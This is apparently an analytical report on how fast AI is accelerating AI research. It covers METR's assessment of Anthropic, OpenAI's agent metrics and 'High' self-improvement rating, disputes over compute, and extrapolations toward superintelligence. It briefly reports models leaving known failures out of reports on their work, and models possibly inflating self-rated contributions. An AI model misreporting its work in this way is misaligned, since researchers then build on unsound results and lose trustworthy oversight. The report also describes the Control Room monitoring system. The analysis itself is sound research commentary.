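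METR has reason to distrust such estimates. In its early-2025 trial, AI slowed programmers down by about 20%, but they thought it had made them about 20% faster. If Anthropic's staff overestimated in the same proportion, a fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. There is no strong reason to expect the same proportion, however. Kwa attributes part of the programmers' error to inexperience with AI, which isn't a problem at Anthropic. But many of Anthropic's staff have little recent experience of working without AI to compare against. One employee told the company that they had not written any code themselves for about five months.

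The twelvefold figure is especially hard to accept as a measure of research labour. Under Greenblatt's rule, a twelvefold increase in labour would make research almost four times as fast with no extra compute, which is about twice METR's estimate for Anthropic's overall progress. Either staff are counting extra output that adds little to research, or other bottlenecks limit the gain much more than the rule implies.

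OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its compute. A team of ten that would rather have six people with agents than ten without them presumably thinks the agents make each person at least 1.67 times as productive. Under Greenblatt's rule, the compute answer implies an uplift of only about 1.34.

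These are rough conversions of stated preferences. People may dislike saying they would give up colleagues, and a team that lost frontier agents might still have weaker ones. But when OpenAI's researchers had to weigh agents against colleagues, they valued the agents far less than a fourfold gain would justify, since such a gain would let a quarter of the team do all of the work.

### How much research Claude leads

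Anthropic's automation index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development in which Claude takes the lead under human supervision. It is more relevant to a self-improvement loop than measures of how much code AI writes, because it covers research as well as programming. The estimate rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which is very fast and would be hard to explain if models had learned only to write more code.

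The figure is still weak evidence of how much faster research has become. Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, that alone would make research only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because Claude's share can grow through additional tasks. If people complete 100 projects and Claude leads 35 more that nobody would otherwise have attempted, Claude leads 26% of the projects but has saved people no time. The extra projects may also be the least valuable ones.

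Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. If those models overrate Claude's contributions by the same amount every month, the ratings are too high but the trend is still informative. The trend becomes unreliable if newer versions of Claude get better at making their contributions look important. The success rate on open-ended coding tasks has the same weakness because a Claude model judges it, and Anthropic adds that changes in the work people give Claude can affect the rate in the short term. Having outside researchers rate a sample of projects would help show how much of the rise is real.

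### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing the work and setting the priorities. Help Net Security reported at the time that people had intervened in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

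OpenAI reported that by October, agents succeeded without help on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

The gain since March matters even though agents still fail often. Suppose a researcher needs 20 minutes to assign a three-hour task to an agent and check the result, can tell whether the agent succeeded, and does the task herself if it failed. At the March success rate of 23%, delegating the task takes her an average of 2 hours and 39 minutes of work, saving 12% of her time. At 46%, it takes 1 hour and 57 minutes, saving 35%.

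OpenAI's researchers are also using far more AI. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at the prices customers pay, 62% more than in September. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day, roughly double the threshold for that group a month earlier. These figures show that researchers find agents useful when they don't pay for them personally, but not how much research the company gets in return.

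### Why the 80% horizon barely moved

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam points to a more discouraging OpenAI chart, which covers real research tasks. From January to July 2026, the length of task on which models succeeded 80% of the time stayed near 15 minutes, while time horizons on METR's benchmark doubled about every four months. If Naam's reading is right, benchmark gains were not making models much more reliable at the work that matters most for the self-improvement loop.

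The chart and OpenAI's later figures seem to conflict, but they can both be correct. METR's S-shaped curve offers a rough way to compare them. Fitted to the success rates for the two lengths of task, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths, the curve gives these horizons:

| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | About 50 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | About 2 hours and 10 minutes | About 16 minutes |

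The longer horizon more than doubles while the shorter one barely changes, because success on the longest tasks rose proportionally more, which flattens the curve. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data, so the fit can't confirm Naam's reading. But it shows that his flat line is compatible with substantial progress. Some of that progress may have come after July, when his chart ends.

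The relevant time horizon depends on how closely people supervise the agent. A researcher who checks every result can benefit from an agent that succeeds half the time. An agent working alone on a chain of tasks needs to be much more reliable, because its failures compound. OpenAI's data therefore support a growing speedup from supervised agents, but provide little evidence that agents are close to carrying out the whole research cycle unsupervised.

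### What OpenAI's "High" rating means

On November 17, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on two new models. It rated the larger one, GPT-6.2 Astra, "High" in AI self-improvement. Astra was the first model with this rating that OpenAI had released to the public. The smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach the "High" threshold. OpenAI had said earlier that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached it either.

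OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the rating to classify risk. A model rated High could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and the company must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. For self-improvement, the High threshold was an effect, relative to 2024, equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The next level, Critical, required either fully automated AI research or developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

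A High rating therefore means that Astra can usefully assist researchers, not that it can build its successor. If such an assistant did as much work as one extra person for each researcher, labour would double and, by Greenblatt's rule, research would go about 1.5 times as fast. An AI assistant could do more than that by working on many tasks at once, so the speedup can't be worked out from the rating alone.

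OpenAI used five tests to reach the rating, which Mowshowitz lists in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The models had to find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, write faster code for one of the company's chips, reduce the training time of a small language model, improve an existing model with further training, and build models for data competitions. Each test has a definite answer or a numerical score, so they leave out the open-ended judgement that agents lacked in the shadow evaluations. Mowshowitz calls the jump on the training-time test huge, but thinks the tests are good enough only alongside experience of using the model internally. He also notes that Astra and Sol scored almost the same on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, which suggests that crossing the threshold didn't require a large jump in general ability.

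Another finding that matters for research speed is that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. If an agent reports a successful experiment without mentioning that half of the runs crashed, a researcher may build on an unsound result. OpenAI warns that misleading accounts of experiments could pass its checks and affect later models.

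Before expanding Astra's internal use, OpenAI improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). These safeguards take staff time and computing power, which reduces the net speedup from using the model.

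## How much AI is speeding up Anthropic: METR's assessment and the disputes about it

In November 2026, METR published an outside assessment of research at Anthropic, based largely on the company's private records. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Critics have disputed both the cause and what the doubled pace implies about the future.

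### What METR could see

METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also learned how the efficiency of the company's algorithms had changed over time and which staff had produced which advances, and it saw internal documents on what agents had contributed by themselves. It interviewed about 15 key staff, according to extracts quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data for the same reason.

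NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for assessments like this one, although AI companies give it free use of their models. But METR depended on Anthropic for help with the data. Two of the company's researchers often met METR's staff, collected figures, ran analyses and commented on the work.

METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on missing evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially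 sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal.

Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one, which goes further than METR's own description. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. A better reason to take the hidden evidence seriously is that it changed the minds of METR's team. They had not expected a substantial acceleration, reasoning that research gets harder and progress depends on growing compute, so a large acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in something else. After seeing the data, most of the project's staff came to believe that the pace had roughly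 doubled, though some disagreement remained.

### From benchmark scores to a doubled pace

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

One of Anthropic's calculations in April had given almost the same ratio, but it depended mostly on a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Indian Express, METR's calculation also included later models, including three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The ratio stayed close to 1.9, which makes it less likely that Mythos was an isolated jump.

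However, the index doesn't rule out an isolated jump. By Anthropic's calculation, Mythos scored about 6 points above the old trend when it appeared, roughly halfway through the year METR analyzed. If progress had then continued from that higher level at the old pace, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year would still have risen about 1.6 times as fast as before, because a jump in the middle makes the line steeper. That figure is within METR's interval, near the low end.

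METR says it would not be surprised if the true acceleration was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. This range is wider than the statistical interval, which covers only the uncertainty in estimating the two slopes from the scores. The wider range also reflects doubts about whether the index is a good measure and whether the earlier period is a fair comparison.

METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too high:

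- Something other than AI may have contributed more to Anthropic's research than METR assumed.
- The AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers.
- Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The last of these could change the result considerably. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% higher than measured, the acceleration falls from 1.9 times to about 1.6 times. The second limits METR's conclusion to well-specified tasks. Progress on open-ended work, where agents have done poorly in tests, could have accelerated much less.

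The estimate could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and it notes that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects. Automating more research could bring further acceleration.

### Why METR credits AI with most of the acceleration

METR, which had the figures for training compute, is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. A laboratory that triples its training compute every year can expect the extra compute to add roughly the same number of index points each year, so compute would make the line steeper only if it started growing faster than before. Todd had favoured an unusually large training run as one explanation for the jump at Mythos. METR's conclusion weakens that explanation, at least as an account of the whole year.

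METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October, but Infobae notes that METR considered this number very uncertain. Anthropic was moving at 1.9 times its old pace, so removing 80% of the increase leaves about 1.2 times the old pace without help from AI. AI's share had grown over time. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up.

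Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that outsiders can't retrace how METR arrived at 80%, because Anthropic redacted the reasons. The public part of the argument is that training compute doesn't explain the change, while interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace. METR gave very little weight to the informal polls in which staff reported a twelvefold gain. Staff put little effort into their answers, and one person's gain is not the same as the company's.

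AI mainly assisted Anthropic's researchers. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. But METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

OpenAI's researchers, like Anthropic's, rely heavily on agents, yet OpenAI's internal capabilities index has risen at close to the pace of the industry as a whole. If the two companies' indices are comparable, which they may not be, either Anthropic gets much more research out of its AI than OpenAI does, or a good part of Anthropic's acceleration has causes that OpenAI doesn't share, such as catching up.

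### The dispute over experiment compute

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that progress has accelerated but thinks METR gives AI too much credit. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, separate from what is used to train the final model. If AI lets researchers devise and program more experiments, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips to run those experiments, and some of the acceleration would then come from the additional chips.

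He uses Greenblatt's rule, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute an exponent of 0.45. If AI triples effective labour and experiment compute stays the same, progress becomes 3^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast, which would explain nearly all of METR's figure. But if experiment compute also triples, progress becomes three times as fast, which is more than METR observed. So if Anthropic increased experiment compute in proportion to effective labour, AI must have less than tripled that labour.

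Doubling the pace of progress, for example, would need only twice the labour and twice the experiment compute. Twice the labour by itself makes progress 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, which is 46% of the gain, and the extra compute supplies the rest. Tadepalli himself concludes that AI's share falls below half, and he says this doesn't depend on the exact equation.

AI's share depends on how one counts it. If the compute is added first, progress becomes 1.37 times as fast, and the extra labour then supplies the remaining 63% of the increase. When two inputs make each other more useful, there is no unique way to divide the result between them. In this example, AI's share is around half and clearly less than 80%, but whether it is above or below 50% depends partly on the order in which the inputs are counted.

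A bigger weakness is that Tadepalli has no figures for the growth in experiment compute and infers it from Anthropic's incentives. Anthropic had the money to buy chips, since Todd estimated that its revenue was growing about tenfold a year. But supply is limited, and chips used for experiments can't serve customers at the same time. METR considered experiment compute when it looked for bottlenecks and may already have allowed for it in the 80%. If Anthropic published how fast its experiment compute grew before and after October 2025, outsiders could test his argument directly.

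Tadepalli concludes that his argument strengthens the case for regulating research compute, because limiting it would remove a large part of the acceleration. A loop that needs more chips for every increase in AI labour would also slow down sooner if chips ran short. But his argument doesn't show that AI had little to do with the extra chips. If Anthropic bought them because AI had made its researchers so productive, the purchase is part of a wider feedback loop, though not one that could run on software alone.

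### Anthropic's twofold threshold

The cause of any speedup also matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The July 2026 version defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research rather than to compute or other inputs.

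Anthropic's public position moved quickly in 2026:

| Date | Source | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| April | System card for Claude Mythos Preview | AI's contribution is "well short of" a sustained doubling |
| August | Risk report | Catastrophic risk from automated research is low for the models of July 15 |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Progress is at least 1.5 times as fast |
| By early November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Progress is about 1.7 times as fast |
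| Early November | Filing for its share offering | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the twofold threshold |

In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier version of Anthropic's reasoning, finding that the February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research at an earlier stage than the report considered.

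METR was less critical of the August report but still partly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July 15 models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, Anthropic was at least several months late in recognising it, while its models were improving unusually fast.

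Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has crossed the twofold threshold. METR's public numbers make this plausible but leave doubt about both conditions. The policy compares the present with the fastest sustained rate of the past, whereas METR compared it with the whole period before October 2025. If Anthropic once sustained a rate 20% above that period's average, the 1.9 becomes 1.6 and falls short. The second condition is easier to meet, because it requires only that the acceleration be plausibly attributable to AI. But if Tadepalli is right about the chips, much of the acceleration would come from an input that the policy explicitly separates from AI.

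McCandlish, who is responsible for applying this policy at Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis and say where it stood in relation to the policy.

### How much faster researchers must be working

By Greenblatt's rule, AI has to multiply researchers' output by about 3.5 to double the overall pace. Kwa, writing for METR (2026), guessed in July that this could happen "in the next year or so". METR's central estimate for October suggests it may have taken only a few months.

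The estimate surprised Ryan Greenblatt more. In April, Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt wrote that for such a gain, AI would have to be as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including thinking, writing and meetings. He thought this very unlikely, but said that if he came to believe it, he would expect very powerful AI to arrive far sooner.

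According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's range starts at 1.3. Without extra compute for experiments, truly doubling the pace of progress would take almost the fourfold gain he had doubted. Greenblatt later helped Cotra with the modelling for her response to METR. His argument from April points to much earlier dates if METR is right about both the pace and the cause. But if Tadepalli is right, a twofold gain in labour could be enough, and the case for a radical change is weaker.

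Cotra arrives at a much larger number than Kwa because she adds a step to account for progress coming from more training compute as well as better algorithms. If each normally contributes half and compute's contribution stays the same, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's part in it, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.

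Second, she assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important to finding better algorithms. Progress then depends on the square root of labour, so researchers need 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as much labour. The third step raises this again, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Each later advance takes more work, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra concludes that the necessary gain may now be about tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain.

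Cotra says a tenfold gain in this sense would be like researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have matched the speedup however many people it hired.

Cotra finds that her figure agrees surprisingly well with the twelvefold gain that staff reported, but this adds little support because METR considers those polls very weak evidence. Her estimate also assumes that AI and better algorithms caused the whole doubling. If experiment compute grew in proportion to labour, she would not need to square the 2 to 3 in her second step. The dispute over experiment compute therefore determines whether the estimated productivity gain is impressive or hard to believe without seeing it.

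### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence

Cotra gives the most dramatic reading of METR's result in her essay's subtitle, writing that if acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She considers it reasonable to assume by default that the speedup will keep growing as capabilities improve.

A simplified example shows how much depends on the word "compounds". Suppose research now runs at twice the old pace, and the pace doubles again after every two years' worth of progress at the old pace. The next doubling takes 12 months, the one after it 6, then 3, and so on, so the endless series of doublings fits into two years. If each doubling instead requires twice as much progress as the last, every doubling takes 12 months. The pace still rises eightfold in three years, which would be enormous, but it doesn't explode at a fixed date. If each doubling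 requires four times as much progress as the last, the doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months, and the acceleration fades.

METR's figure can't show which of these is closest to the truth, because it covers only one doubling of the pace. Cotra's conclusion further assumes that AI caused the doubling, that its help will keep growing fast enough to outpace the difficulty of finding new ideas, and that experiments and training runs won't become the new bottleneck. It also assumes that progress on well-specified tasks will carry over to the other abilities superintelligence would require, including judging which research is worth doing. Cotra herself calls the extrapolation naive, and it is best read as what would follow if no obstacle slowed progress.

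METR's search for bottlenecks gives the extrapolation some support. It found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. METR infers a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its final assessment. Finding no barrier to further progress also doesn't show that progress will accelerate again, since it could continue at the present pace for years.

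Others have reached similar dates by different methods. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads and projected near-full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027. These forecasts share much of their evidence, since all of them draw on how fast one company's research is changing. They also aren't all forecasts of the same thing, since AI could take over nearly all of Anthropic's present research tasks while each further improvement became harder than the last.

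### Does the result refute Naam?

In late September, a few weeks before METR's report, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That corresponds to a multiplication factor k of 0.1 to 0.2, so each unit of outside progress would eventually become 1.1 to 1.25 units in total. Naam's estimate is much lower than the k of roughly 0.6 that Cunningham and colleagues got from Anthropic's staff reports. Naam stressed that better data could change his estimate.

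METR's figures allow a simple check. If a steady loop gets a fraction k of its current progress from earlier AI improvements, k can be read off as AI's share of all progress. At 1.9 times the old pace, with AI causing 80% of the increase, AI supplies 0.72 of 1.9 units of progress, so k is about 0.38. The same calculation with other inputs gives:

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | AI's share of the increase | Implied k | How much stronger the loop must be to sustain itself |
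|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 80% | 0.18 | 5.4 times |
| 1.9 times | 45% | 0.21 | 4.7 times |
| 1.9 times | 80% | 0.38 | 2.6 times |
| 3 times | 80% | 0.53 | 1.9 times |

On METR's central estimates, the loop is about twice as strong as the top of Naam's range. At that strength, the threshold is no longer a remote possibility, and a few more generations of better models might reach it. But Naam's conclusion still holds at the lower end of METR's range, and it very nearly holds if AI's share is just under half, as Tadepalli proposes. The claim that METR has refuted Naam therefore depends on the 80% figure, which is the part of the assessment that outsiders can check least.

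The calculation probably understates the loop's strength. It counts only AI's contribution to the increase since October 2025, although AI was already helping somewhat before then. It also assumes the loop has reached a steady state, when the newest models have not yet had their full effect on research. But some of AI's early contribution may have come from easy improvements that nobody had found time to make, in which case k would fall once those ran out.

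None of the four cases in the table reaches the threshold. For k to reach 1 in this calculation, AI would have to be responsible for all of Anthropic's current progress, but METR found that it mostly assists people. So even by METR's own numbers, the loop still depends on outside effort. Those numbers are a less reliable guide to the loop in 2027, because the feedback can strengthen as models take over more of the work.

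### Why a doubled pace is not yet a chain reaction

A feedback loop well below the self-sustaining threshold can still double the pace of research. Suppose people supply one unit of progress in every generation of models, and each unit leads to half a unit more in the next generation. The pace rises from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.88, and levels off at 2. To tell such a loop from a self-sustaining one, researchers would need to know whether each increase in the pace is smaller than the one before.

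METR's published comparison has one slope before October 2025 and one after it, so it can show that the pace rose but not whether the increases are growing or shrinking. Splitting the last year in half would provide a first look, but the uncertainty in each slope would be nearly three times as large because each half contains fewer models over a shorter time. The 95% interval for the full year already runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a real change between the halves could easily go undetected. The only public hint of such a change is METR's remark that some growth rates had recently risen further, and the public can't see which rates it means.

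If ideas are getting harder to find and neither staff nor chips start to grow faster, a one-time gain from AI should gradually wear off. If Anthropic is still moving at twice its old pace in two years under those conditions, AI's contribution must have kept growing to offset the harder research. That would be good evidence of strengthening feedback, even without further acceleration.

It would still not show that the feedback loop could run without more staff or computing power, because METR found only that training compute did not grow faster than before, not that it stopped growing. Anthropic could test this more directly by keeping one research team's members and chip budget fixed while replacing only its AI models over several generations. If the team's gains grew from one generation to the next, the feedback loop would be getting stronger without hiring or new data centres.

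## Limits from computing power, data, electricity and money

If AI could supply as much research labour as a laboratory wanted, the laboratory's progress would instead be limited by its supply of chips, training data, electricity or money. It needs chips to test ideas, run the AI researchers and train the next model. Because a laboratory can copy an AI researcher in seconds but can't do the same with chips, it would probably run short of chips for experiments first.

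AI labour would also take up computing power. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model writes about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours. If the model matched an expert, OpenAI could get about 20 million researcher-days of work every day, but only by using all the computing power that now runs its models, including what it uses to serve customers. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues, who quote the figure, think spending on this is probably still small compared with spending on experiments and salaries.

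### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The effect of a chip shortage depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), the same kind of measure that Kwa used for code and other work. Let K be experiment compute, L research labour and F useful research effort. The standard formula is

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. If σ is infinite, this becomes F = γK + (1 − γ)L, and each extra researcher adds the same amount even without new chips. If σ is zero, F is whichever of K and L is smaller. Research then needs labour and compute in fixed proportion, as a taxi firm needs drivers and cars. Once every car has a driver, more drivers add nothing.

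Suppose that labour and compute start at 1 and have equal weight, and that only labour grows:

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 50.5 | About 5,000 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | None |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | Just under 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any σ below 1 limits what extra labour can achieve, but the limit may be high. At σ = 0.8, extra labour could still increase research effort up to sixteenfold on the same chips, which would be a huge but temporary acceleration.

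Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when a loop on a fixed stock of chips would run away. If σ is above 1, it does so whenever r, the returns to research, is above 1, as in models that ignore experiments. If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's exponent must exceed 1, so the exponent of 0.55 in Greenblatt's rule would require an r above 1.8. Cunningham and colleagues show that an input's exponent equals its share of spending if a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, and they cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. An exponent of one third would require an r above 3, and most estimates for AI research are well below that.

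If σ is below 1, a runaway requires ideas to get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then set off a runaway without AI.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ, using 27 yearly observations of wages, staff, chip rental prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers in this period. A laboratory that can easily replace researchers with computing power should respond by buying much more of it per researcher, and σ measures the size of that response. The estimate was 2.58, which suggests that extra AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

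They then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. They reasoned that a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one, so a laboratory's research capacity depends on how many tests it can run near the scale of the leading models. This change lowered the estimate of σ to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean fixed proportions.

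The answers differ because frontier models grew faster than computing power got cheaper. If the price of a calculation falls tenfold while a frontier model needs 100 times as many calculations, each near-frontier experiment costs ten times as much. The laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout the period. Measured per calculation, compute was getting cheaper, so the laboratories were probably using it to replace researchers. Measured per near-frontier experiment, it was getting more expensive, so they probably bought it because they couldn't do without it.

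Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu took the ratio of research to training compute from a single report on OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to every company and every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs they were studying. They put OpenAI's research compute at a third of its training compute. A study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found instead that experiments took 90% of the company's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

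The high estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. Falling below the threshold would hardly matter at first, because with equal weights the ceiling would be about 300 times the starting level.

Later work has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61 for substitution between research tasks, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but this figure comes from a model of the whole economy, so it is weak evidence about an AI laboratory.

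An experiment could estimate σ better. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, but say this would be expensive. Using AI agents as the labour would cost less. Their cheapest proposal is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Such a survey probably wouldn't help much, because managers can't guess precisely enough. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2. With 100 times the labour, which only AI agents could supply, research effort would be about fifteen times higher if σ is 2 than if it is 0.5.

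### Getting more from each experiment

A laboratory short of chips could try to learn more from small experiments. If researchers could predict a frontier model's behaviour from experiments at a thousandth of its scale, the same chips would support a thousand times as many useful experiments. More efficient algorithms don't have this effect by themselves, because they reduce the computing power each experiment needs but also let the laboratory train a stronger frontier model, which the experiments then have to match. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might get better at it, but may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales.

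More thinking can also partly replace experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 at three levels of reasoning effort and found that it got more out of its experiments when it used more computation to think. In one version, the harness made the model keep working while an experiment ran, until the model had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. During this time, the model often predicted the numerical result and listed the conditions under which it would stop the experiment early. We would expect this if σ were well above zero, though the evidence comes only from a set of test tasks.

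Computing power for experiments may become the limit only once AI agents are good enough at research to use it well. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), researchers reran a set of projects with OpenAI's Codex agent on much faster chips. The average score that an AI reviewer gave the resulting papers did not improve, going from 4.51 to 4.26, and the researchers blamed poor experimental design. The agents in the shadow evaluations had a similar weakness.

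### How much algorithms owed to bigger computers

A loop on fixed chips would depend entirely on better algorithms, so it matters how fast algorithms have improved and whether they could have done so without more computing power. Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that differ widely:

| What the estimate covers | Gain in efficiency per year | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
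| Training language models to a fixed level, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Training image-recognition systems to a fixed level | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 |
| Running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| All improvements to language models, including those after the main training phase | 3.5 times in one study, 10 times in another | Not given |
| Only those training improvements that help equally at every scale | 1.1 times | Not given |

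The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. For example, only some count improvements made after the main training phase. The last row reflects a deeper problem, which is that the gain from an innovation can depend on the scale of training. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, then projected the results to the scale of frontier models. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Of this, a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, and everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6. The transformer is one of the scale-dependent changes, since its savings are much larger in big training runs than in small ones.

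Whether a software loop runs away could depend on which of these estimates is right. Tadepalli assumes that research labour grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing growth in efficiency by growth in labour gives an r of about 1.4 with the estimate for running open models, but only about 0.1 with the estimate that excludes scale-dependent gains.

The value of 0.1 is probably too low for a leading laboratory, because its computers are already enormous and it could still benefit from a new design that works only at large scale. But with fixed chips, it would lose the extra benefit that earlier discoveries brought each time its computers grew. The right figure therefore probably lies between the two, and existing data can't narrow it much further. Some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated web pages from the training data, have also already been made.

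### Chips, electricity and money

The world's total AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to a study that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Another study they cite found that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though there is little good data after 2024. If both rates continued, the number of near-frontier experiments that a fixed share of the world's chips could support would fall by about a quarter every year. To compensate, laboratories would have to give research a larger share, extrapolate better from small tests or let their biggest models grow more slowly.

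Chan and colleagues point out that better hardware typically depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, so a laboratory can't escape a shortage quickly. In the short run, even if AI researchers suddenly improved, they would have to use chips and data centres that already exist or are well under way.

Electricity supply has to grow as chips are added. At 3.3-fold growth a year, computing power rises 36-fold in three years. Even if the chips' energy efficiency doubled every two years, they would need about 13 times as much electricity at the end of those three years. A software loop on existing chips would hardly change the amount of electricity needed, so electricity mainly limits the expansion of computing power.

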